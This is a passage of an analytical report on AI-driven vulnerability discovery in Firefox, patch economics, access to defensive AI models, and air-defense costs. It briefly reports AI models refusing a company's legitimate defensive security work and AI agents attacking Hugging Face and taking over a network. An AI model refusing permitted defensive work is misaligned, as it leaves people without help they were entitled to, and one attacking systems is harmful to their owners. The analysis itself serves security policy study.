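| Firefox 161 | November 24 | 110 | Counted one by one |

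The last three counts come from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and International Business Times' *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) gives a count of 76 Firefox vulnerabilities for late September.

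April's 423 was already a count of individual bugs, so it is roughly comparable with the counts for October and November, although Tamindir warns against comparing the 167 with the counts for earlier releases. November's two main releases fixed at least 210 flaws, and Mozilla's list of advisories shows two smaller security releases that month. November's total was therefore at least half of April's and about ten times the monthly average for 2025.

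These counts show that the April sweep missed many flaws. Firefox isn't necessarily becoming less safe, since Mozilla and others are searching much harder than they did in 2025. In July, Mozilla also fixed two flaws whose exploit code was already public, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). Mozilla knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

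Weak evidence suggests that the worst flaws are becoming rarer. High-severity flaws fell from 65% of the fixes in Firefox 159 to 54% in Firefox 161, based on the breakdown in HeadTopics' *Firefox 161*. But the number of sandbox escapes rose from 13 to 20 over the same four weeks. Two releases are too few to establish a trend.

### The arithmetic of new flaws

Firefox keeps changing, so Mozilla has to deal with new flaws as well as old ones. A simple model tracks the stock of open flaws, S. Each month, defenders find and fix a fraction d of the stock, and developers add b new flaws:

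next month's S = S − d·S + b

The stock stops changing when fixes equal new flaws, so that d·S = b. It therefore settles at

**S = b/d**

The table compares a b of 20, which is close to the number of flaws Mozilla fixed each month in 2025, with a b of 100.

| Share of open flaws fixed each month (d) | Stock if b = 20 | Stock if b = 100 | Average time a flaw stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 months |
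| 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| 50% | 40 | 200 | 2 months |

Better searching can greatly reduce the number of open flaws, but it can't keep that number at zero while new flaws continue to appear. Even a defender who fixed every open flaw each month would face 20 new ones the next month.

The number of fixes per month is a poor guide to the size of a settled stock of flaws. With b at 20, defenders fix 20 flaws a month whether 40 or 1,000 are open. Mozilla's steady rate of about 20 fixes a month in 2025 was therefore compatible with a very large hidden stock. Some of the flaws Mozilla fixed in 2026 had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

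A sudden improvement in searching is more informative, because it produces a burst of fixes that then fades. Suppose the stock is 1,000 flaws and d jumps from 2% to 50%. Defenders fix 500 flaws in the first month, 260 in the second, 140 in the third and only 24 in the eighth. If April was the first month for Firefox, November was the eighth, and Mozilla fixed at least 210 flaws that month. That doesn't fit the optimistic version of the model, in which a strong search quickly drains a modest stock.

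One explanation is that the stock was much larger and the search covered less of it. With b still at 20, a fall from 423 fixes in April to 210 in November implies a d of about 10%. Firefox would then have had about 4,200 open flaws in April and about 2,100 at the start of November. At that rate, fixes would take more than two further years to fall to 30 a month. These figures are rough because they use only two months of data and assume that d stayed constant, although Mozilla may well have used better models as the year went on.

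A less hopeful explanation is that b has risen, perhaps because AI now writes more of the code. If November's fixes only kept up with new flaws, developers would be adding at least 210 a month. Mozilla acknowledged this kind of risk in a footnote to its April announcement. If AI makes programs too complicated for people to understand, flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as search tools improve.

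The older versions of Firefox help separate the two explanations. Mozilla maintains some of them for years, adding fixes but no new features. It fixed 167 flaws in Firefox 159, 145 in a branch that began with July's Firefox 153, and 80 in a branch from 2023, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*. If the flaws in the older branches were all among the 167, at least 48% of the 167 were about three years old or more, and at most 13% had entered the code since July.

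Most of the flaws Mozilla fixed in that release were therefore old, which favors the first explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because searchers may have looked harder at old code than at new code.

The ratio b/d doesn't depend on the rival's wealth, which is important for a minority owner. An owner who can pay for a higher d gets a smaller stock of flaws, however rich the rival becomes, though the richer searcher still finds most of the remaining flaws first.

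An owner can also reduce b by checking code before anyone uses it. If these checks catch a fraction c of new flaws, the stock settles at b·(1 − c)/d. With b at 20 and d at 50%, catching 90% of new flaws reduces the stock from 40 to 4. Reducing it to an average of one would require catching 97.5%. In May, Mozilla planned to have its models scan each change as developers add it to the code, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files.

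### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

Defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as attackers, because they can patch them, but this overlap used to look small. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, so an attacker could expect most of a collection to stay usable for a long time.

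That rate is about 0.5% a month. The rough estimate for Firefox above, 20 fixes a month from a stock of about 4,200, also implies about 0.5% a month before 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since RAND studied other software and only flaws for which someone had built a working exploit. If d for Firefox has since risen to 10% a month, an attacker who held 100 randomly chosen zero-days would have about 28 left after a year, compared with about 94 at 0.5% a month.

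This assumes that defenders can find the flaws an attacker knows about as easily as they find other flaws. A rich attacker may know of flaws that the defender's tools tend to miss, and those would stay unfixed for longer.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some of the less serious bugs that Claude found in Firefox were the kind traditionally found by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. But Claude also found types of logic error that fuzzing had missed. The separate searches of FFmpeg also found largely different flaws.

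Firefox 159 provides a similar hint. Of the 167 flaws listed for that release, Mozilla's staff reported 102, OpenAI reported 41 and independent researchers reported 24. All 41 of OpenAI's were high-severity, and its AI security agent, Codex Security, found 34 of them. Mozilla had been searching the same code with AI models for more than half a year without fixing the flaws OpenAI reported. Mozilla may have found some of them too, because the advisory lists only the credited discoverer of each flaw.

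If Mozilla published the duplicates, outsiders could estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. For two independent searches of the same code, the calculation is

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by the first × flaws found by the second) / flaws found by both

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 40. If 20 flaws appear on both lists, the code probably has about 200. If only one does, the code has about 4,000, with a wide margin of error. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the easy flaws first, as teams using similar AI models probably would. So even when the overlap is high, a better model could still find more flaws.

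### Getting the fixes to users

A fix protects only the people who install it. Everyone else still has the flaw, now called an n-day, and attackers can learn about it from the fix itself. Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had seen signs that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions. Attackers may therefore no longer need an expert, or access to a restricted model, to exploit users who update late.

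Mozilla has two main ways to narrow this window. It keeps the details of most fixed flaws private until the majority of users have updated. Since September it has also released a new version of Firefox every two weeks (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). By comparison, Firefox 153 and 154 came out four weeks apart. If developers finish fixes at a steady rate and hold them for the next version, the average wait falls from two weeks to one. Mozilla can release an urgent fix sooner.

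Fixing more flaws makes users who update promptly safer, but it can leave those who update late worse off. A user who was a month behind in 2025 was exposed to about 20 flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, compared with at least 210 for a user who was a month behind in November 2026. Most of those flaws had been in the code all along, but attackers could now look for clues to them in the patches.

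Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of flaws or releasing patches more often. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users can keep up with almost no effort. Other software is harder to keep patched, and an owner who runs a factory or a data center may have to test each patch and stop some machines to install it. Old equipment may get no patches. Mozilla, for example, plans to end support in March 2027 for the last version of Firefox that runs on Windows 7 and 8.

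Many software projects also lack a staff like Mozilla's. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found more than 500 previously unknown flaws across open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Someone has to check each report. Before 2026, many AI-generated reports were plausible but wrong, and it took a good deal of time to reject reports that took almost no effort to produce. Newer tools produce better reports, but someone still has to fix each real flaw.

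heise's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April* doubts for this reason that Mozilla's hopes will extend to software in general, since someone would have to check every program and fix it quickly. A wealthy owner can reduce its own exposure by paying for patching staff, replacing old machines and funding the open-source projects it relies on. But money can't always make an outside supplier work faster, and an owner who depends on hundreds of suppliers is exposed to the slowest of them.

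### Making the task smaller

Owners can also use software that allows fewer kinds of flaw. Many of Firefox's flaws are memory errors, in which a program uses memory incorrectly and may let an attacker take control. The most common type, use-after-free, occurs when a program keeps using memory after releasing it. It accounted for 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 and 48 of the 110 in Firefox 161.

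Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by rejecting code that could cause them. Use-after-free errors made up 58% of the flaws in Firefox 159. If new code contained 58% fewer flaws, b would fall from 20 to about 8, and with d at 50%, the stock would settle at about 17 instead of 40. Flaws in old code would remain until someone fixed or replaced it.

Mozilla was one of the first companies to adopt Rust, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older C++ code. Rust also prevents only some classes of flaw. It would not stop a program from trusting the wrong website, for example. AI may make rewriting cheaper, though the rewrite could introduce new logic errors.

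A design change can remove a whole class of flaws without a complete rewrite of the software. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla made the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser unchangeable by default instead of continuing to fix these flaws one at a time. In the logs of its AI searches for flaws, Mozilla later saw many attempts to escape this way, all blocked by the new design. An attacker with a larger budget would only have made more failed attempts. But some protective designs have flaws too, and one bug Mozilla fixed in 2026 let an attacker escape a separate sandbox for third-party code libraries.

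With formal proof, programmers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the code always does it. One of Schneier's readers argued that this is the only sound approach, because people find more bugs every time they look harder. If the proof covers every property that matters for security, the defender no longer has to find flaws before the attacker does.

A formal proof guarantees only that a program meets its written requirements, and only if the assumptions about the hardware and other software hold. A proof that a payment program follows its rules doesn't help if the rules let a thief approve a payment with a stolen password. Each change to the program also requires a new or updated proof. Formal proof is therefore most practical for small programs that rarely change and protect a great deal, such as those that approve transfers or separate a data center's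 customers from each other. The cost of a proof depends on the program and on what the owner wants to prove, not on how much a rival can spend.

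## Who gets the defensive tools, and how soon

Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, to find many of the flaws it fixed in April 2026. Developers released the strongest cyber models of 2026 in stages, so most owners had to wait, and two owners with the same money could get access months apart. Some owners benefited only indirectly, when someone else used a model to fix software they relied on.

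### Who came first

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners for Mythos Preview. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that they could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

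In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the organizations were chosen because of the harm an attack on them would do to others. It estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each.

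OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. In September it limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The group included the US government and companies that OpenAI had already vetted for security work, though OpenAI declined to name them.

Access seems to have depended more on how much others rely on an organization than on its size. In April the two were hard to tell apart, because most companies whose software everyone uses are huge. But the Linux Foundation is a nonprofit, and the June group included other nonprofits that maintain widely used code. Outsiders can't fully separate the two criteria without knowing who applied and was turned down.

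A minority owner may rank low for early access to defensive tools. The owner of a private holding worth $1 billion has little claim to early access if losing it would hurt no one else. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those.

Another OpenAI program favors defenders with small budgets. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, starting in the United States. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for its Daybreak security models, and it later offered one tier of them to verified US government bodies at half price. An owner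 outside these groups may still benefit by buying one of the 35 or more security products and services that other companies have built on the models.

### A lag of four to seven months

Open-weight models limit how long developers can restrict access to AI capabilities, because anyone with the hardware can download and run these models, and users can often remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Its earlier estimate, for open-weight models from January to September 2025, was 6 to 10 months.

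AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models lagged further behind on long attacks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had been behind the frontier. AISI gave these long tests less weight because it had fewer of them.

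AISI also cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, put Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, significantly below the frontier. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was roughly where the frontier had been five months before, if the token budgets were similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes that estimate for the later GLM-5.3, so half a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag.

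AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much it protects them depends on how fast they work. The table shows how many open flaws are left when attackers get an equally good open-weight model, if defenders with the new model fix a constant share of them each month and no new flaws appear.

| Share of open flaws fixed each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
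|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 87% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

The middle row is close to the rough estimate for Firefox, whose developers are unusually well equipped. Even there, half to two thirds of the flaws would remain when the lag ended.

If nobody else is fixing its software, an owner without access can start searching for flaws only when the open-weight model is released, which is also when attackers can start. The model's price is unlikely to stop the owner. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

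A rival that already has the strongest model could spend that half year searching an excluded owner's systems. OpenAI monitors its testers, which makes such misuse riskier for them, but this monitoring doesn't cover a rival that trains its own model.

### Owners who patch late

Many owners would waste the preparation time even if they had the tools. Murphy and Stone call firms "trailing-edge organizations" if they run old or custom software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some businesses without a policy may still update automatically, so the 32% figure probably understates how many patch promptly.

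Companies used to be able to neglect security at fairly low risk, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, most steps of an attack needed people, and police sometimes caught the attackers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three limits by doing the work, coaching beginners, and removing the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers.

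A lower attack cost exposes owners who were previously too small to be worth attacking. In the earlier example, each attack had a fixed cost of $50 million, and an attacker broke even on a holding of $1 billion. If AI cuts that cost to $5 million and nothing else changes, the break-even holding falls to $100 million. An owner with $500 million then becomes worth attacking, even though their wealth hasn't changed.

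Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack much faster. AI could then work out which companies run the software and look for similar flaws in the same code, so that one patch would not stop the attack. Old, custom-built code is especially exposed because its owner can't rely on a supplier to fix it.

Money alone does not fix slow patching. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had security staff, an executive in charge of them and regular audits. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax managed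 patches, and the company had not acted on the audit's recommendations.

WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, spread in the same year through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. An owner can therefore lose a great deal to an attacker who gains little, and the break-even conditions for profit-seekers don't account for this.

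Both cases predate modern AI, and Murphy and Stone's forecast for 2025 onward is based more on argument than on measurement. Later events fit it only loosely. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" and takes it as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialize. But disclosures don't show that attacks occurred, and a successful search for flaws by defenders would also produce a wave of them. The Astra models' takeover of the Zero Energy network is also hard to interpret because, according to Help Net Security, the network's machines had only patches from before September 2026. We can't tell how a fully updated network would have fared.

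### One fix for every user

Unlike guards and walls, a software fix can be copied at almost no cost. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. Much of their defense comes from the large companies that write their software, repair it and watch for attacks.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company found a Firefox flaw while testing GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on the browser. Several teams had apparently built their attacks on the same flaw. Every user who installed the update got the same protection, regardless of their wealth.

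Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, uses AI models to search for security flaws in open-source software such as Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. Trail of Bits engineers check each finding before a project's maintainers see it. The engineers also write patches, since maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

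By early November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* had counted 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%, and 1,376 still had no patch. At the average pace since the start, the remaining 1,583 issues would take more than a year to clear, even if nobody found any more.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much sharing can save. Two owners each have $1 billion and a first-year defense budget of $10 million. Each owner's system has 1,000 flaws that cost $40,000 apiece to find and fix. One owner uses the same software as 999 others, and they all split the cost of finding and fixing its flaws. The other had a system custom-built and pays the full cost alone. Each owner also pays $1 million to test and install the fixes.

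| | Shared software | Bespoke system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing all flaws | $40 million | $40 million |
| Owners who split the bill | 1,000 | 1 |
| This owner's part | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Testing and installation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total for this owner | $1.04 million | $41 million |

The first owner can pay for the fixes with about a tenth of one year's budget. The second needs four years' budgets, as in the earlier example of patching over several rounds, and stays exposed to the rival until it has paid in full. The two owners are equally rich, so the difference comes entirely from how many others need the same fixes.

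Sharing the cost of fixing flaws works only if enough users pay. If half of them contribute nothing, the other half's $20 million covers 500 fixes, and everyone is still exposed to the other flaws. A subsidy can replace the missing contributions.

Shared software is also a more attractive target for thieves, as Breunig conceded. A thief who could take $100,000 from each user would gain up to $100 million from one flaw in the shared system, compared with $100,000 from a flaw in a custom one. The danger is greatest for users who install fixes late. Sharing is still much better for an owner who updates promptly. An owner with unusual needs can get most of the benefit by keeping the custom part small. If only 100 of the 1,000 flaws are in custom code, the total falls from $41 million to about $5 million.

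### Depending on the provider

An owner who relies on somebody else's model can lose it within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company said it was trying to restore access to the two it had disabled. For an owner outside the United States, access therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on a company.

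Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use Anthropic's models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Forlini reports that the models refused and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate security work.

Owners who use these tools also give up some privacy. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. An owner who has a model search its code for flaws may leave the provider with a list of those flaws.

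Subsidies can deepen the dependence. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's products (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*), and OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months. Once the credit runs out, a water utility that has built its security routine around those products will pay OpenAI's prices unless OpenAI renews the subsidy or the utility switches.

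Fixes that an owner has already installed keep working after access ends, but the owner loses the ability to find further flaws. An open-weight model on the owner's own hardware is a sensible fallback, because no provider can withdraw it and the code stays private. Such a model is about half a year behind the newest ones. The lag matters little while the owner is still fixing old flaws that any recent model can find, but it matters a good deal against a rival with the newest model.

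## Drones, missiles and the price of shooting them down

An interceptor missile may cost millions of dollars and works once, whereas a software fix costs almost nothing to copy and keeps working for years. Air defense is therefore a harder case for a minority owner with buildings or machines to protect. It is also one of the few kinds of defense with actual prices from recent wars.

### What the cost-exchange ratio counts

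Analysts often compare the two sides with the cost-exchange ratio, the price of stopping a weapon divided by the price of the weapon:

(interceptors fired × price of one interceptor) / price of the weapon

At a ratio of 100, the defender spends $100 for every dollar the attacker spends. If interceptors were the only defense, the cost ratio k would be the inverse, 0.01, far below the 15 used in the running example.

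The table assumes one shot at one drone.

| Interceptor | Its price | Price of the drone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Missile-2, fired from ships | $2 million | $2,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard Missile-2, fired from ships | $2 million | $30,000 | 67 |
| Patriot (newest version), fired from the ground | $5 million | $35,000 | 143 |
| AMRAAM, fired from aircraft | $1.03 million | $35,000 | 29 |
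| Sidewinder, fired from aircraft | $447,000 | $35,000 | 13 |

A drone used by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, is widely reported to cost $2,000, according to *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* puts the cheapest Houthi weapons at $30,000. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* gives the $35,000 price for an American copy of the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies into its target, and the prices of the two air-to-air missiles. Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem. Rakiety PAC-3 MSE nie mogą powstać bez krytycznych dostaw* (2026) reports that a new Patriot interceptor costs more than $5 million, but Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* gives $3 million to $4 million.

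The cost ratio for the same naval missile is 15 times higher with one drone price than with the other, so any single figure is rough. The ratio also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects and doesn't account for each side's wealth. A defender 100 times richer than the attacker can afford a ratio of 100 as easily as one as rich as the attacker can afford a ratio of 1. Nor does the ratio show whether the defender has an interceptor to fire.

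### Defending ships in the Red Sea

From 2023 the Houthis fired drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea, which carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade that year. US warships defended the merchant ships and themselves.

A destroyer costs about $2 billion, so firing a $2 million interceptor is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than a tenth of a percentage point, even before counting the crew. But 1,000 such shots cost as much as the ship, while 1,000 drones at $2,000 each cost the Houthis $2 million. A captain can be right to fire every time even though the navy spends far more than a much poorer opponent. CSIS concludes that the United States could not afford to do this forever, and that air defense gave it time to end the threat some other way.

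Cheaper defensive weapons gave less protection. The destroyer USS Gravely once destroyed a cruise missile with a rapid-fire gun whose rounds probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of the ship. Such a gun also can't protect merchant ships some distance away. Crews can only use the weapons they loaded in port, and they tend to load missiles good enough for the worst threat, which they may then have to use on drones.

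The price of defense therefore depends on the area to cover. An owner with a single building can rely on short-range guns that would be little use for guarding a long pipeline.

A count of interceptions leaves out some of the benefit of air defense. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that long-range defenses keep enemy bombers from coming near. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, an early paper in operations research, warns against comparing weapons one by one when they affect each other. If missiles force aircraft to fly low, where guns can hit them, the guns will have a low cost per kill only because of the missiles.

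### How many weapons get through over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukraine with small front-line drones, propeller-driven Shaheds, faster jet-powered versions, and ballistic missiles, which come down too fast for most defenses. The interception rate determines how many weapons Russia has to launch for each one that gets through:

launches per arrival = 1 / (1 − interception rate)

| Weapon | Period in 2026 | Interception rate | Launches per arrival |
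|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet and Molniya front-line drones | October 29 to November 4 | 91% | 11 |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys | November 22 to 28 | 91% | 11 |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | October | 66% | 2.9 |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | November 22 to 28 | 77% | 4.4 |
| Ballistic missiles | July | 15% | 1.2 |

The front-line figures come from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), and the Shahed figures come from two UA.News articles, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success, supplied all of these figures. *Ukraine’s Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, gives the figure for ballistic missiles and puts the rate for jet-powered drones lower, at about 50%.

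When interception rates are high, small differences greatly change how many drones must be launched for one to get through. UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) quotes an aviation expert who puts the rate for conventional drones at 95% to 99%. At those rates, one drone would get through for every 20 to 100 launched, compared with one in 11 on the General Staff's figure.

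A high interception rate also raises the cost of each weapon that gets through. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May, so each one that gets through costs Russia about $16,500. A Lancet costs up to $68,000, so each one that gets through costs up to about $750,000, if both types get through equally often. We still can't tell which side is spending more, because the General Staff did not disclose what it used to stop them.

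Ukraine's cheapest new weapon against Shaheds is the interceptor drone. In May the defense minister said that the rate at which interceptor drones shot down Shaheds had doubled in four months, while the number of Shaheds Russia launched each month was rising by 35%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026). An interceptor that hits half the time costs less per kill than a $35,000 Shahed if its price is below $17,500. Cheap interceptors have probably moved the cost ratio a long way toward defense against slow drones.

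Russia has responded with faster drones. Jet-powered drones made up almost 60% of the Shaheds and decoys it launched in the last full week of November, and nearly 80% of those that got through. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that interceptor crews have told the BBC some Shaheds are now too fast for them. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that Ukraine relies heavily on fighter aircraft against jet-powered drones, and that new interceptor drones under test have shot down dozens of them. The interception rate rose from 66% in October to 77% in late November, which suggests that Ukraine may be catching up, though one week is limited evidence.

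No cheap defense yet works against ballistic missiles. A Patriot interceptor costs about $5 million, and its manufacturer is developing a version that would cost around $2.5 million. Russia can fire up to 350 ballistic missiles a month, while Ukraine receives about 12 Patriot interceptors a month, according to its president. Even if every interceptor hit, they would stop only about one missile in 29 at that rate of fire. Ukraine wants 300 interceptors for the winter, which would cost $1.5 billion. Its backers might raise that sum, but nobody can make the interceptors quickly enough.

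### When factories are the limit

During the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in 2025, US forces fired about 80 SM-3 interceptors from ships and more than 150 THAAD interceptors from the ground, according to CSIS. THAAD hits ballistic missiles at a longer range and a higher altitude than Patriot does. CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors* reports that the Pentagon planned to buy 37 THAAD interceptors for the following year, about a quarter of the number fired in the war.

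A larger war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. By CSIS's count, Iranian forces launched over 2,000 drones and at least 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates were high but not perfect, and that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

By November, CSIS estimated that US forces had used 1,596 to 1,697 of the 2,330 modern Patriot interceptors they started with. Replacing 1,650 of them at $5 million each would cost about $8 billion, or roughly half of one percent of the $1.5 trillion defense budget proposed for 2027. But the manufacturer delivered only 620 in 2025, a record. At that pace, replacing them would take 2.7 years even if allies received none, and allies usually get about half.

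Park concludes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the problem today is time rather than money. The Patriot missiles in the 2027 budget request will not start to arrive until May 2029. The manufacturer plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, though Gulf News reports that rocket motors are in short supply.

A simple formula separates the production limit from the money limit. A defender with a stock of S interceptors fires n at each of L incoming missiles a day and receives q new ones a day. If n·L is greater than q, the stock lasts

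S / (n·L − q) days

In its first four days of attacks, Iran launched about 125 ballistic missiles a day. If defenders had used only Patriots and fired two interceptors at each missile, a stock of 2,330 interceptors would have lasted about nine days at that rate. New interceptors made during those nine days, at a rate of 620 a year, would have extended the defense by less than two hours.

Iran's ballistic missile launches fell by 90% within about a week. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, which probably explains part of the fall. A rich defender can save interceptors by attacking whoever is firing at it, but a small owner may not be able to.

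The stocks are secret, so estimates differ. CSIS estimated in July that 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors were left, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), but *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites unnamed sources who put the remainder at little more than a fifth. Cohen and colleagues also reported that military advisers raised the shortage before President Trump called off a planned round of strikes. The shortage is greater against an opponent closer to America's size. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, estimated that the Pentagon had less than 10% of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China, according to Defense One (2026).

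Defenders can get around the production limit by buying these missiles early, since CSIS assumes they keep for about 20 years, or by buying weapons that are easier to produce. The United States has cheap interceptor drones, but it had too few in 2026 and sometimes fired $1 million air-to-air missiles at Iranian drones instead. Congress had provided $7.7 billion for low-cost missiles and drones in 2025, but thirteen months later the Pentagon had left more than 90% of it unspent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026).

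### What a national shield costs

Golden Dome is the US government's plan for a missile shield over the whole country. The Pentagon has not published a design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) priced one of its own. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (CBO, 2026) puts the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That averages $60 billion a year, or 4% of the proposed defense budget, so the US, as the richest state, could probably afford it.

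Golden Dome would spend $743 billion of its $1.2 trillion on 7,800 satellites armed with interceptors. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that they could engage 10 long-range missiles at once. The interceptors have to strike during the three to five minutes in which a missile's engines burn, so they must be close to the launch site. Satellites in low orbits keep moving, so most of them are too far away at any moment. Firing twice at each of 10 missiles takes 20 satellites within reach, or one in every 390 in orbit. Each satellite lasts only about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

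The space layer therefore costs about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If engaging 20 missiles took twice as many satellites, an adversary could offset the extra satellites by building 10 more missiles, for far less than $74 billion each.

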